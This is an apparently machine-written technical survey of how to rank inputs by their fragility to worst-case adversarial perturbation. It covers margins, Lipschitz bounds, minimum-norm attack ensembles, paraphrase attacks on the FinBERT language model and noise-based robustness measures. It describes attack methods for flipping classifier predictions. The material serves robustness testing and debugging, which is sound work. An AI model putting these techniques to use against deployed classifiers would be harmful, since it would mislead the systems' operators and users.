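# Finding the data points most fragile to worst-case perturbation in a learned representation

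## Encoders, embeddings and what a worst-case change is

A neural network that classifies images, sounds or texts turns each input into a list of numbers, then uses those numbers to assign a class. A tiny, well-chosen alteration is enough to change the class of some inputs, while others keep their class under much larger alterations. To find the fragile inputs, researchers look for the smallest change to each data point that an opponent could use to alter its class. This change is called "worst-case" to distinguish it from random noise, which rarely points in the most damaging direction in a space of thousands of dimensions.

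The phenomenon is older than deep learning. In its taxonomy of attacks, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, traces it to 1988 and to work from 2004 on linear spam filters. Szegedy and colleagues later showed that deep image classifiers have the same weakness, and coined the term "adversarial example" for the altered input.

People who debug datasets could use a fragility ranking to look for bad labels or odd inputs. Testers could use it to focus limited effort on the inputs most likely to fail, and operators may want a system to abstain on fragile cases and hand them to a person. Raina and Gales (2023), in *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, also name two uses in training. One is picking the most useful samples to learn from, and the other is saving computing time by generating adversarial examples only for the samples most open to attack.

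### Encoder, embedding, head and margin

Much of this literature cuts a classifier in two. The *encoder* $g$ maps an input $x$ to a vector $z = g(x)$, the *embedding* (also "learned representation" or "latent vector"). The *head* $h$ maps the embedding to a class. The whole classifier is then

$$f(x) = h(g(x)).$$

Papers use different names for the two parts of the network. Zhu, Zhang and Evans (2020), in *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization*, call $g$ a representation and $h$ a downstream classifier, while Zeng, Su and Huang (2021), in *Certified Defense via Latent Space Randomized Smoothing with Orthogonal Encoders*, use "encoder" and "classifier". The analyst chooses where to split the network, and Zeng and colleagues move the split deeper or nearer the input to trade off computing demands. A point therefore has no single embedding,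 and an embedding distance means little unless the layer is specified.

Sometimes the split between encoder and head comes from how the system was built, as when a company downloads a public encoder and trains only a small head on its own data. Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026) study this arrangement in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*. An attacker with access only to the public encoder can craft inputs that mislead heads the attacker has never seen.

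The head usually computes a score $s_j(z)$ for every class $j$ and picks the highest. If $\hat y$ is the predicted class, the *margin* is its lead over the runner-up:

$$m(z) = s_{\hat y}(z) - \max_{j \neq \hat y} s_j(z).$$

When the margin is zero, the two classes tie. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) defines an attacker's objective as the best rival score minus the score of a chosen class. If the chosen class is the one the model predicts, this objective is the negative of the margin. Margins are in units of score, and scores have no natural scale. Multiplying every score by ten makes every margin ten times larger but doesn't move the boundary between the classes.

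### Norms, budgets and adversarial examples

To compare changes one needs a size for them, and a *norm* supplies it. For a change $\delta$ with coordinates $\delta_i$, the $L_p$ norm is

$$\|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

*It Is All About Data*, a survey by Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues (2023), describes the four common ways to measure the size of a change. For the change $(3, -4, 0)$, $L_0$ counts the altered coordinates (2), $L_1$ adds up the absolute changes (7), $L_2$ is the straight-line distance (5) and $L_\infty$ is the largest absolute change (4). $L_0$ is usually called a norm, though strictly it isn't one. The choice matters because a small $L_\infty$ limit lets every pixel of an image change slightly, while a small $L_0$ limit lets a few pixels change completely. The points that are fragile under one may not be fragile under the other.

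The *perturbation budget* $\epsilon$ is the largest change allowed, $\|\delta\| \le \epsilon$, in a stated norm and a stated space. In images it stands in for what a person would fail to notice, and Raina and Gales are frank that it is only a proxy. An *adversarial example* is then an input $x + \delta$ with

$$f(x+\delta) \neq f(x), \qquad \|\delta\| \le \epsilon.$$

Some authors compare the new prediction with the true label $y$ instead of the old prediction. Zhu and colleagues do this when they define *adversarial risk* as the share of points for which some input within $\epsilon$ gets a label other than $y$. The two definitions agree for points the model classifies correctly but can differ for points it misclassifies. Comparing with the true label counts a misclassified point as a failure even with no perturbation, though it may take a very large perturbation to change the model's wrong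 prediction. This case matters to someone looking for mislabelled data.

A fixed budget shows only whether each point's prediction can be flipped within it. To rank points, one finds the smallest change that flips each point's prediction, called its *minimum perturbation*. A point is fragile if its minimum perturbation is small compared with those of other points.

The last definition concerns the encoder. It has *Lipschitz constant* $L$ if, for every pair of inputs,

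$$\|g(x) - g(x')\| \le L\,\|x - x'\|.$$

$L$ caps how much the encoder can stretch any distance.

### Changed inputs, changed embeddings, changed distributions

The word "robustness" covers several things, as Xiong and colleagues warn, and "worst case" is no better. People use it for three different exercises.

One way is to alter a single input within a budget $\epsilon$ and see whether the prediction flips. An attacker can do this through a camera, a microphone or a text box. Lei and colleagues give two conditions that are easy to confuse: the altered input has a different embedding, $g(x+\delta) \neq g(x)$, or it has a different prediction, $h(g(x+\delta)) \neq h(g(x))$. Almost any alteration changes the embedding, but only a changed prediction makes a point fragile in the sense defined above.

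In another test, the analyst skips the encoder, adds a vector $\eta$ with $\|\eta\| \le \tau$ directly to the embedding, and checks whether the head's prediction changes. The test is fast because the head is often a single layer whose boundary is easy to compute. But attackers can rarely change the embedding directly, so Zeng and colleagues call a guarantee that holds for the head alone "frustratingly useless."

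In the remaining kind of worst-case change, the adversary may replace the distribution that each class's data come from with a nearby one, changing which points appear or how often they appear. "Nearby" often means a small Wasserstein distance, which measures how far mass must move to turn one distribution into the other. The usual version averages this distance over all the mass, while the $\infty$-Wasserstein distance, $W_\infty$, is the farthest that any of the mass has to move.

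Zhu and colleagues prove an exact relation between altered inputs and altered distributions. Let $\mu$ be the distribution of inputs. Then

$$\mathrm{AdvRisk}_\epsilon(f) = \sup_{W_\infty(\mu',\,\mu)\,\le\,\epsilon} \Pr[f(X') \neq Y],$$

where $X'$ follows the altered distribution $\mu'$. In words: the worst error rate over all distributions within $\epsilon$ equals the adversarial risk. The reason is that a cap on the longest trip hands every point its own allowance of $\epsilon$, just what an attacker on single inputs has. A cap on the average lets the opponent pool the allowances. With a hundred equally weighted points and an average budget of 1, the opponent may leave ninety-nine alone and move one of them by 100. Zhu and colleagues accordingly file the averaging versions under distribution shift, and a result about one kind of opponent does not carry over to the other.

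### What an embedding distance implies about the input

The Lipschitz constant connects altered embeddings with altered inputs. Suppose the embedding of $x$ lies at distance $d$ from the nearest point where the head changes its class. An altered input $x'$ can flip the prediction only if its embedding travels at least $d$, so

$$d \le \|g(x') - g(x)\| \le L\,\|x' - x\|, \qquad\text{hence}\qquad \|x' - x\| \ge \frac{d}{L}.$$

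With $d = 5$ and $L = 10$, no input change smaller than 0.5 can flip the point. Zeng and colleagues use this step to turn a certified radius in the embedding (a proven lower bound on the minimum perturbation there) into one for the input. Their theorem defines $L$ as the head's constant, but their proof uses the encoder's, which is correct.

A similar bound covers the head. *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) shows that if a head's weight vectors have length at most 1 and its scores are scaled by a common factor $\beta$, an embedding change of size $\tau$ moves any one score by at most $\beta\tau$. The lead of one class over another can therefore shrink by at most $2\beta\tau$, so flipping the prediction requires $\tau \ge m/(2\beta)$, where $m$ is the margin. Dividing by $L$ as before gives a lower bound of $m/(2\beta L)$ on the input change.

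These lower bounds can be far too low, because $L$ is the most that the encoder stretches distances anywhere in the input space, and it may stretch them much less around a given point. Zeng and colleagues avoid this problem by building encoders that preserve every distance exactly, so $L = 1$ and the bounds are nearly tight. Ordinary encoders don't preserve distances exactly, and even computing a good value of $L$ for them is hard.

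Dividing by $L$ also makes the ratio $d/L$ independent of the embedding's scale. Shrinking all embeddings by a factor of ten makes every change in the embedding ten times smaller, but the classifier's decisions can stay the same because the head can undo the scaling. The ratio stays the same too, since $d$ and $L$ shrink by the same factor. Zhu and colleagues object to an earlier definition of robust features because it depends on scale.

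### Embeddings that no input produces

A point is safe against any change up to size $d/L$. A small $d$ doesn't prove that the point is fragile, however, because the vector on the far side of the boundary may not be the embedding of any input.

*The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) states that the internal activations a fixed network can produce form a subset of the activation space. For example, an encoder that ends in a ReLU, the function that replaces negative numbers with zero, never outputs a negative coordinate, so if a change to an embedding makes a coordinate negative, no input produces the resulting vector. Word embeddings are even more restricted, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words occupies at most 50,000 points in the embedding space. *Interpretable Adversarial Training for Text* (2019) notes that the perturbed vectors of an earlier training method typically matched no word.

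Pierazzi and colleagues observe that the map from real objects to feature vectors is in most cases neither surjective (some vectors have no object) nor injective (some objects share a vector). In software, even when a vector has a corresponding object, that object must be a working program that still does what the attacker wants. NIST reports the same problem in network security, where attacks designed for continuous data produced infeasible examples.

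Two results on large language models seem to conflict. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that steering a model by adding a vector to its internal activations almost surely leads to states that no prompt can produce. The proof does not cover quantization, the rounding of a model's numbers to a few bits, but an experiment with a 4-bit model gave consistent results. Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, prove that several standard building blocks are surjective, meaning they can reach every output. Any continuous function becomes surjective when placed inside Pre-LayerNorm, the arrangement in GPT-style models that normalises a block's input and adds the original input back to the result. Without this arrangement, neither softmax attention nor a two-layer network with ReLU or GeLU activations is surjective in general.

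The two results are compatible. Jiang and Haghtalab let the input be any real vector, whereas a prompt is a string from a finite vocabulary. Surjectivity means only that some input exists for each output, and they note that it may be infeasible to find. Fragility is narrower because the input must lie within $\epsilon$ of the original.

An embedding flip can still matter when that exact vector is unreachable, because an attacker needs only some reachable vector on the wrong side of the boundary, and one may lie close by. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* leaves to future work the question of how close steered states come to those that real prompts produce. Until someone finds an actual input, a small embedding distance is only a reason to suspect that a point is fragile.

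### Six points on a line

In a toy classifier, each embedding is a single number. Class A has points at 0, 1 and 4, and class B has points at 5, 8 and 9. The head predicts A below a threshold of 4.5 and B above it, so it classifies all six points correctly. The encoder has Lipschitz constant 2, so moving an input by one unit moves its embedding by at most two. The example does not specify the inputs' coordinates.

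| Embedding | Class | Distance to the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 4.5 |
| 1 | A | 3.5 |
| 4 | A | 0.5 |
| 5 | B | 0.5 |
| 8 | B | 3.5 |
| 9 | B | 4.5 |

### Three meanings of "uncertainty"

Consider the point at 4. Someone who says that it is "uncertain" could have any of three things in mind.

They may mean the model's uncertainty about the label. Many heads turn their scores into probabilities, and a split of 55% for A and 45% for B indicates more uncertainty than 99% for A.

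They may mean doubt about the data distribution. Three points give little evidence of where class A lies. Perhaps most of its members sit near 1 and the point at 4 is an outlier, or perhaps the class reaches well past 4.5 and the sample missed that part. The model can label the point at 4 with complete confidence even though this question is unresolved.

Or they may mean doubt about the size of the point's minimum perturbation. The model determines that size, but it is usually unknown. A successful attack shows that it is no larger than the change the attack used, and a proof of the kind above gives a lower bound. The gap between the two reflects what the analyst doesn't know, and more computation may narrow it.

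Label doubt is the easiest of these to measure, but ranking points by it can give a different order from ranking them by fragility. With two classes and a linear head, the margin is proportional to the embedding's distance from the boundary, so the least confident points are also the nearest to the boundary in the embedding. With more classes, the constant of proportionality differs between pairs of classes, and the order can change. The encoder also stretches some regions of the input space more than others, so the order can change again when distance is measured in the input space, where the attacker works.

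Raina and Gales trained a detector to recognise attackable samples and compared it, on two standard datasets of small images, with one that flags the samples on which a model is least confident. The trained detector did better, and they conclude that uncertainty is an inadequate proxy for distance to the decision boundary. Confidence may still be useful as a first filter.

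## How near each point is to a changed prediction

In symbols, the minimum perturbation of an input $x$ is

$$r(x) = \min\{\,\|\delta\| : f(x+\delta) \neq f(x)\,\}.$$

The same definition works in the embedding if the head $h$ replaces $f$. If the head is linear, an exact formula gives the smallest change that alters the prediction. The only way to look for that change in a whole deep network is to search, and the search can miss it.

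### The formula for a linear head

A linear head gives class $j$ the score $s_j(z) = w_j \cdot z + b_j$, where $w_j$ is a vector of weights and $b_j$ is a constant. Write $m_j$ for the predicted class's lead over class $j$. Adding a vector $\eta$ to the embedding changes this lead by $(w_{\hat y} - w_j)\cdot\eta$. A vector of length $\|\eta\|_2$ can cut the lead by at most $\|w_{\hat y} - w_j\|_2\,\|\eta\|_2$, and it does so only if it points straight at the boundary between the two classes. The lead therefore reaches zero at a distance of $m_j$ divided by the length of the weight difference, and the nearest boundary sets the minimum perturbation:

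$$r(z) = \min_{j \neq \hat y} \frac{m_j(z)}{\|w_{\hat y} - w_j\|_2}.$$

(Strictly, the two scores tie at this distance and the prediction changes just beyond it.)

The minimum runs over every rival class because the one with the second-highest score may not have the nearest boundary. For example, if the second-highest class trails by 1 and its weight difference has length 2, its boundary is 1/2 = 0.5 away, while a class that trails by 1.5 with a weight difference of length 5 has a boundary 1.5/5 = 0.3 away.

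The divisor depends on the norm used to measure the perturbation. For $L_\infty$, it is the sum of the absolute weight differences. For example, with a lead of 3.5 and a weight difference of $(3, 4)$, the minimum perturbation is $3.5/5 = 0.7$ in $L_2$ and $3.5/7 = 0.5$ in $L_\infty$.

The six-point example takes this form if the scores are $-z$ for class A and $z - 9$ for class B. The scores tie at the threshold, 4.5, and the weights differ by 2. The point at 4 has scores of −4 and −5, so its margin is 1 and its minimum perturbation is 1 divided by 2, or 0.5. The formula gives the distance to the threshold for all six points. Since the encoder's Lipschitz constant is 2, no input change smaller than 0.25 can flip the point at 4.

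### Searching a deep network

A deep network's decision boundary is curved, and no formula gives the nearest point on it, so minimum-norm attacks search for that point by following gradients. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, describe one that they adapted from an older attack. It estimates the distance to the boundary by treating the network as linear around the input, and uses that estimate as its starting radius. Each step changes the input in the direction that most favours a wrong class, then pulls the result back inside the current radius. The radius shrinks towards the smallest successful change so far if the network misclassifies the altered input, and grows otherwise. After 500 steps the attack returns the smallest change that worked. Because the search can get stuck, Scionis and colleagues also run it from random starting points and aim it separately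 at each of the nine most likely wrong classes.

An attack may miss a smaller change that also alters the prediction, so its result is only an upper bound on the minimum perturbation. Running several attacks and keeping the smallest result for each point can lower this bound but doesn't prove that it is tight.

Any ranking from attacks is provisional. Suppose attacks change the prediction for one point at a distance of 0.3 and for a second point at 0.5. The second point may still be more fragile, because a better search might change its prediction at 0.2. Confirming that the first point is more fragile requires a proven lower bound above 0.3 on the second point's distance, which attacks don't provide.

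### The robustness–perturbation curve

Given a minimum perturbation for each of $n$ points, one can plot the share of points that survive each budget:

$$\rho(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\,r(x_i) > \epsilon\,],$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the six-point example, with distances in the embedding, the curve starts at 100%, drops to 67% at 0.5 and 33% at 3.5, and reaches zero at 4.5. The area under it is the average minimum perturbation, about 2.83. Scionis and colleagues give a minimum perturbation of zero to any input that the network already misclassifies, so their curves start at the ordinary accuracy. A curve measured with attacks can lie above the true curve but never below it.

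Most published comparisons report the curve at only one budget. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks models by the share of images that survive AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks run at one budget per norm. To measure the whole curve, Scionis and colleagues assembled a pool of seven minimum-norm attacks. They used 30 image classifiers that other researchers had trained to resist attack, 20 for CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and 10 for ImageNet (larger photographs in a thousand classes), with 1,000 images for each. On 17 of the models, a greedy procedure divided a fixed number of queries, each one forward or backward pass through the network, among the attacks. It always gave more queries to the attack that improved the curve most per query. They kept the other 13 models for testing.

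With 12,000 queries per image, the resulting ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack over the whole curve on all 13 test models in $L_1$, on 12 in $L_2$ and on 10 in $L_\infty$. This comparison leans towards the ensembles, because its yardstick is the best result from the same pool of attacks, and because Scionis and colleagues had to piece AutoAttack's curve together from runs at ten budgets. A comparison at AutoAttack's own reference budgets avoids both problems:

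| Norm | Test models where the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack | Mean difference in surviving images |
|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ | 10 of 13 | 0.6 points fewer with the ensemble |
| $L_2$ | 13 of 13 | 1.5 points fewer with the ensemble |
| $L_\infty$ | 5 of 13 | 0.2 points fewer with AutoAttack |

The averages are small, but results on single models matter more for finding fragile points. On one ImageNet model, 20.3% of images survived AutoAttack in $L_2$ and 15.5% survived the ensemble, so at least 48 of the 1,000 images survived AutoAttack but had an adversarial example within the budget. On another model, in $L_\infty$, the ensemble missed at least nine images that AutoAttack flipped. It is therefore sensible to run both and keep the smaller result for each point.

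The curves also cross, so a model's rank depends on the budget. When Scionis and colleagues recomputed AutoAttack's ranking of models at ten budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in $L_2$. Rank depends as much on the norm. The CIFAR-10 model that came first in $L_\infty$, the norm its makers had trained it for, finished in the bottom half in each of the other three norms.

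All seven attacks need gradients. Scionis and colleagues warn that these attacks can't faithfully evaluate a network with masked gradients or non-differentiable steps. On such a network, many fragile points would appear safe.

### Attackability in concept layers

In a concept bottleneck model, the embedding is a list of named attributes, such as "has a curved beak", each scored between 0 and 1. The head on top is usually linear, so the exact formula applies and nobody has to search. Sridhar (2026), in *When Interpretability Becomes a Liability*, turns the formula into an *attackability score*,

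$$a(z) = \frac{1}{r(z) + 10^{-8}},$$

where the tiny constant prevents division by zero. In the six-point example the scores are 2 for the points at 4 and 5, about 0.29 for those at 1 and 8, and about 0.22 for those at 0 and 9. The order is the same as for $r$, but an average of reciprocals gives the most fragile points the most weight.

The score is exact only for a linear head. For a head with several layers, Sridhar treats the gradients at the point as weights, which is accurate for small changes. The result can be larger or smaller than the true minimum perturbation, because the boundary may curve towards the point or away from it, so it is not guaranteed to be the conservative lower bound Sridhar describes.

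Sridhar tried the score on photographs of 15 bird species with 312 attributes. A standard model had an average attackability of 2.196 and an average perturbation of 0.46. Sridhar then trained models with a penalty on small minimum perturbations. At a penalty strength of 0.083, the average perturbation rose to 14.3 and accuracy fell from 72.2% to 70.2%. At a strength of 0.1, the average perturbation rose above 4,200 and accuracy fell to 61.6%, a loss of 10.6 percentage points, although the abstract reports a loss of 2.2% for this result.

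The figure of 4,200 can't be a minimum perturbation. Concept scores lie between 0 and 1, so no two settings of the 312 concepts are more than $\sqrt{312}$, or about 17.7, apart. The model must predict more than one class, because if it named the same species every time it would be right only about once in fifteen. Moving any bird's concept scores to those of a bird in another predicted class therefore changes its prediction, so every bird's minimum perturbation is below 17.7. The algorithm may be the cause of the error. By default it returns a change that puts the target class ahead of every other class by the same tiny amount. Changing the prediction doesn't require equal margins, so the returned change can be much longer than necessary.

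A longer concept change doesn't always need a longer input change. Sridhar claims that it does, by at least the difference in length divided by the encoder's Lipschitz constant, but an encoder that leaves one input coordinate alone and shrinks the other a hundredfold is a counterexample. Its Lipschitz constant is 1. Moving the embedding by 0.01 along the shrunken coordinate takes an input change of 1, while moving it by 0.02 along the other takes an input change of 0.02. Ranking points by embedding distance can therefore put them in the wrong order unless the ranking accounts for how easily input changes move the embedding in the direction that changes the prediction.

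### Directions that an input change can reach

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, do account for this. They study paraphrases that fool a financial news classifier. A second encoder, the proxy, measures how far a paraphrase differs in meaning from the original, and the budget $\epsilon$ caps that distance.

Sentences are discrete and have no derivatives, so Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari first replace the paraphrases around a sentence with a smooth family. A vector $u$ labels its members, and $u = 0$ is the original. Let $J$ and $K$ be the matrices of derivatives, at $u = 0$, of the classifier's embedding and the proxy's embedding. For small $u$, the classifier's embedding moves by about $Ju$ and the proxy's by about $Ku$. With $A = J^\top J$ and $B = K^\top K$, the squared lengths of these moves are $u^\top A u$ and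 $u^\top B u$. An attacker wants as much of the first as possible for each unit of the second:

$$\lambda^* = \max_{u \neq 0} \frac{u^\top A u}{u^\top B u}.$$

This maximum, $\lambda^*$, is the largest *generalised eigenvalue* of $A$ and $B$, meaning the largest $\lambda$ for which $Au = \lambda Bu$ has a nonzero solution $u$. A perturbation within the budget can move the embedding by at most $\epsilon\sqrt{\lambda^*}$. If a direction moves the classifier's embedding but has no effect on the proxy, the ratio is infinite. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prevent this in their experiments by adding a small constant to the diagonal of $B$.

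A long move flips nothing if it runs parallel to the boundary. Suppose the embedding lies at distance $d$ from the boundary of a linear two-class head, and let the unit vector $w$ point straight across that boundary. Only movement along $w$ counts, so the smallest budget that flips the prediction is

$$Z = \frac{d}{\sqrt{w^\top J B^{-1} J^\top w}}.$$

When the budget is an ordinary $L_2$ norm on the input, $B$ is the identity matrix and $Z$ becomes $d/\|J^\top w\|_2$. This is the formula for a linear head with the gradient of the whole network in place of the weights. For the encoder that shrinks one coordinate, it gives the correct input changes of 1 and 0.02. The matrix $JB^{-1}J^\top$ is also relevant to the problem of embeddings that no input produces, because to first order it describes the ellipsoid of embeddings that the attacker can reach. The ellipsoid is flat in any direction in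 which no input change moves the embedding.

The head is exactly linear here, but the two encoders are only approximately linear near the sentence, with an error that grows as the square of the budget. To see how much this matters, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari tested FinBERT, a language model that classifies the sentiment of financial text, with a general-purpose sentence encoder as the proxy. They generated up to 40 paraphrases for each of 185 sentences and recorded the nearest one that changed FinBERT's prediction. $Z$ had a rank correlation of 0.58 with the distance to that paraphrase. It had an AUC of 0.91 for identifying sentences with a prediction-changing paraphrase within the median budget, meaning that such a sentence had a 91% chance of having a lower $Z$ than a sentence without one.

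Those results need some discounting because Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari computed $Z$ from the embeddings of the same paraphrases whose predictions they then checked, so they did not test it on new paraphrases. The linear approximation is also doubtful at realistic distances. In a separate test with a smoothed version of the input, it held up to a budget of about 0.03, but every generated paraphrase was at least about 0.25 from its original. For every sentence, $Z$ was smaller than the distance to the nearest flip found. Some of that gap comes from the linear approximation and some from the search, since 40 paraphrases may not include the closest one that flips the prediction. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari therefore recommend using $Z$ to rank sentences, not to estimate the budget a flip needs.

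$\lambda^*$ alone is a much cruder measure, because it ignores where the boundary is. The farthest move the budget allowed was typically five to ten times as long as the farthest move towards the boundary.

### Random noise instead of an opponent

Everything so far concerns the most damaging change. A sensor or a poor connection produces random changes, which may have little effect on a point whose prediction an attacker can easily flip.

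Take a linear classifier with two classes and a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 3,072 coordinates. The image lies 0.5 from the boundary. Now add independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to every coordinate. The noise has a typical length of $0.25 \times \sqrt{3072} \approx 13.9$, about 28 times the minimum perturbation. But only its component at right angles to the boundary can change the prediction. That component is a single Gaussian number with a standard deviation of 0.25, and it has to exceed 0.5 in the right direction. If $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian number falls below $t$, then

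$$\Pr[\text{flip}] = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{0.5}{0.25}\right) = \Phi(-2) \approx 2.3\%.$$

Nearly all of the noise goes into the other 3,071 directions, where it has no effect on the prediction. If the noise were only as long as the minimum perturbation, its standard deviation would be about 0.009 and the probability of a flip would be around $10^{-669}$.

*Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2024) defines *average-case robustness* as the probability that a prediction stays the same under noise. The paper describes two hypothetical points that both have an adversarial example within the budget. The model correctly classifies 99% of the inputs near the first point but only 1% of those near the second. A pass-or-fail test at that budget gives both points the same result, though almost any noise would cause the model to misclassify the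 second.

Adding noise to a point many times and counting how often the prediction changes gives an estimate of this probability. Han and colleagues found that the estimate took about 10,000 noisy copies per point to stabilize, so they looked for a formula instead. Randomized smoothing, which turns such probabilities into proven lower bounds on the minimum perturbation, can take 100,000 copies.

For a linear classifier with $C$ classes there is an exact one. The prediction survives if the noise crosses none of the $C - 1$ boundaries with the other classes. Adding up the separate crossing probabilities would count some noise twice, because one noisy copy can cross two boundaries at once. Han and colleagues avoid this with the joint distribution of $C - 1$ Gaussian numbers:

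$$p(x) = \Phi_{\Sigma}\!\left(\frac{d_1}{\sigma}, \ldots, \frac{d_{C-1}}{\sigma}\right).$$

Here $d_j$ is the distance to the $j$-th boundary, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, and $\Phi_\Sigma$ is the probability that every number falls below its limit. The matrix $\Sigma$ holds the cosines of the angles between the directions perpendicular to the boundaries. Evaluating $\Phi_\Sigma$ still takes some sampling, but for a ten-class problem the sampling is in nine dimensions instead of 3,072.

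Deep networks aren't linear, so Han and colleagues offer two approximations. The Taylor estimator replaces each $d_j$ with the lead over class $j$ divided by the length of the lead's gradient at the point. The MMSE (minimum mean squared error) estimator averages the leads and gradients over a few noisy copies of the point before dividing, so it reflects the region the noise covers as well as the point itself.

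Han and colleagues checked both estimators against the 10,000-copy count on four sets of small images. Both were most accurate when the noise was weak, and the MMSE estimator was slightly better. They stayed accurate under stronger noise for networks trained to have small gradients, which behave more like linear functions. The model's own confidence did worst, partly because it doesn't change with the strength of the noise.

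For 50 CIFAR-10 images on an ordinary processor, counting took 1 hour 41 minutes, the MMSE estimator took 41 seconds and the Taylor estimator took 8 seconds. By these times, the MMSE estimator is about 150 times faster than counting and the Taylor estimator about 760 times faster, but the paper's text gives 17 and 35 times.

The images with the lowest average-case robustness tended to have muted colours and an object that blended into its background, while those with the highest were bright and had strong contrast. Robustness also varied greatly between classes. For example, one CIFAR-10 network was more robust to noise on images of frogs than on images of aeroplanes.

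Han and colleagues compared average-case robustness with the model's confidence by training a small network to tell high-scoring images from low-scoring ones on each measure. The network was right 92% of the time for average-case robustness and 58% for confidence. They conclude that average-case robustness identifies noise-prone images better, but the test shows only that sensitivity to noise leaves visible traces in an image and the model's confidence mostly doesn't.

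### When noise and attack rank points differently

With two classes and a linear classifier, the flip probability is $\Phi(-d/\sigma)$. It falls as the distance $d$ grows, so the points rank in the same order under noise as under attack, whatever the noise level. In the six-point example, with noise of standard deviation 1 added to the embedding, the point at 4 flips 31% of the time, the point at 1 about 0.02% of the time, and the point at 0 about 0.0003% of the time.

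With more classes, distance to the nearest boundary and flip rate under noise can rank images differently. Under noise of standard deviation 0.25, an image that lies 0.5 from its only boundary flips 2.3% of the time. A second image might have ten boundaries, all at right angles to one another and all 0.55 away. Noise crosses each of them with probability $\Phi(-2.2) \approx 1.4\%$, and it crosses at least one with probability $1 - 0.986^{10} \approx 13\%$. The second image is harder to attack because its nearest boundary is farther away, but it flips almost six times as often under noise.

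Curved boundaries can distort the ranking far more. For example, a point in 3,072 dimensions might have a class that fills a ball of radius 10 around it and nothing beyond. An attacker needs a change of size 10 to flip the prediction, twenty times the 0.5 needed for the earlier image. But noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 almost always has a length close to 13.9, so it moves the point outside the ball and flips the prediction. The opposite happens when a thin sliver of another class reaches close to a point, because an attacker can move the point into the sliver with a small change, while random noise almost never lands there.

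Rankings by adversarial and average-case robustness should agree when the network is close to linear around each point and each point has only one rival class nearby. They differ where decision boundaries curve sharply or several classes meet. The choice between them depends on what will disturb the input. Han and colleagues recommend adversarial robustness for security, and average-case robustness for understanding and debugging models.

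### When the noise itself is uncertain

A flip probability depends on the noise, and in practice nobody knows the noise exactly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, deal with this by choosing the worst noise from a set. Let $P$ be a set of noise distributions that stay within the budget. The non-parametric probabilistic robustness (NPPR) of a point $x$ with true label $y$ is

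$$\mathrm{NPPR}(x, y) = \inf_{\omega \in P}\; \Pr_{\delta \sim \omega}[f(x + \delta) = y].$$

The size of $P$ determines how close NPPR comes to measuring robustness to an attack. If $P$ holds only one distribution, NPPR is the probability that the prediction survives noise drawn from it. If $P$ holds every distribution, including those that always produce the same change, the worst one can always produce a point's adversarial example, so NPPR is 0 for every point that has one and 1 for every other correctly classified point. For any $P$ between these extremes, NPPR is at most the survival probability under each distribution in $P$ and at least the 0 or 1 that an attack would give.

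Searching over all distributions is impossible, so Wang and colleagues search only mixtures of a few Gaussians. A small network sets the centre, spread and weight of each Gaussian, and training adjusts that network to reduce the true class's lead. The method samples low-resolution noise from the mixture, enlarges it to the size of the image and constrains it to the perturbation budget.

The results fall in between. The experiment below used a standard CIFAR-10 network and let each pixel value change by at most 16 out of 255. The percentages are out of the images that the network classified correctly before any change.

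| Disturbance | Predictions that stay correct |
|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 97.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 95.3% |
| Learned noise (NPPR) | 76.3% |
| AutoAttack | 0.0% |

Every correctly classified image had an adversarial example within this perturbation limit, but ordinary noise changed only a few percent of predictions. A pass-or-fail attack test at the same limit could not rank these images, because they would all fail.

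Wang and colleagues present NPPR as a conservative estimate, but their figures show that the training does not find the worst noise. Noise that may depend on the image includes noise that doesn't as a special case, so its worst case must be at least as bad. Yet the network kept 84.2% of its correct predictions under learned noise that depended on the image, 73.3% under learned noise that did not, and 64.9% under learned noise that depended only on the class. The estimator therefore gives an upper bound on robustness, as an attack does, and the true NPPR for image-dependent noise is lower than 84.2% by an unknown amount.

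A single scale can also connect random noise to worst-case attack without a set of distributions. Wang and colleagues credit Rice and colleagues (2021) with a continuum of measures from average to worst-case performance. A power mean is a simple example of such a scale. It raises the loss (a number that grows as the prediction gets worse) on each of many noisy copies of a point to the power $q$, averages the results, and takes the $q$-th root. At $q = 1$ this is the ordinary average, and as $q$ grows it approaches the largest loss that the noise can produce.

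Suppose one point has a loss of 1 on every noisy copy, while another has a loss of 10 on one copy in a hundred and 0 on the rest. At $q = 1$ they score 1 and 0.1, so the first point ranks as more fragile. At $q = 2$ both score 1. At $q = 4$ they score 1 and about 3.2, so the second point ranks as more fragile.

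## Predicting which points are fragile without attacking each one

Finding a point's minimum perturbation can take hundreds of gradient steps on the model. Several groups have tried to predict fragility with less computation, using other models, a single gradient or the image alone. These methods can work only if points that are fragile for one model tend to be fragile for others.

### Does fragility belong to the point or to the model?

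Strictly, fragility is a property of both the point and the model, because the definition of $r(x)$ contains the classifier $f$. Changing the model can therefore change the ranking. In the six-point example, any threshold between 4 and 5 classifies every point correctly. The points at 4 and 5 are then less than 1 from the threshold, while the other four are more than 3 away, so the same two points are the most fragile under every such model. Their order depends on the threshold, with the point at 4 ranked first if the threshold is 4.2 and the point at 5 ranked first if it is 4.8.

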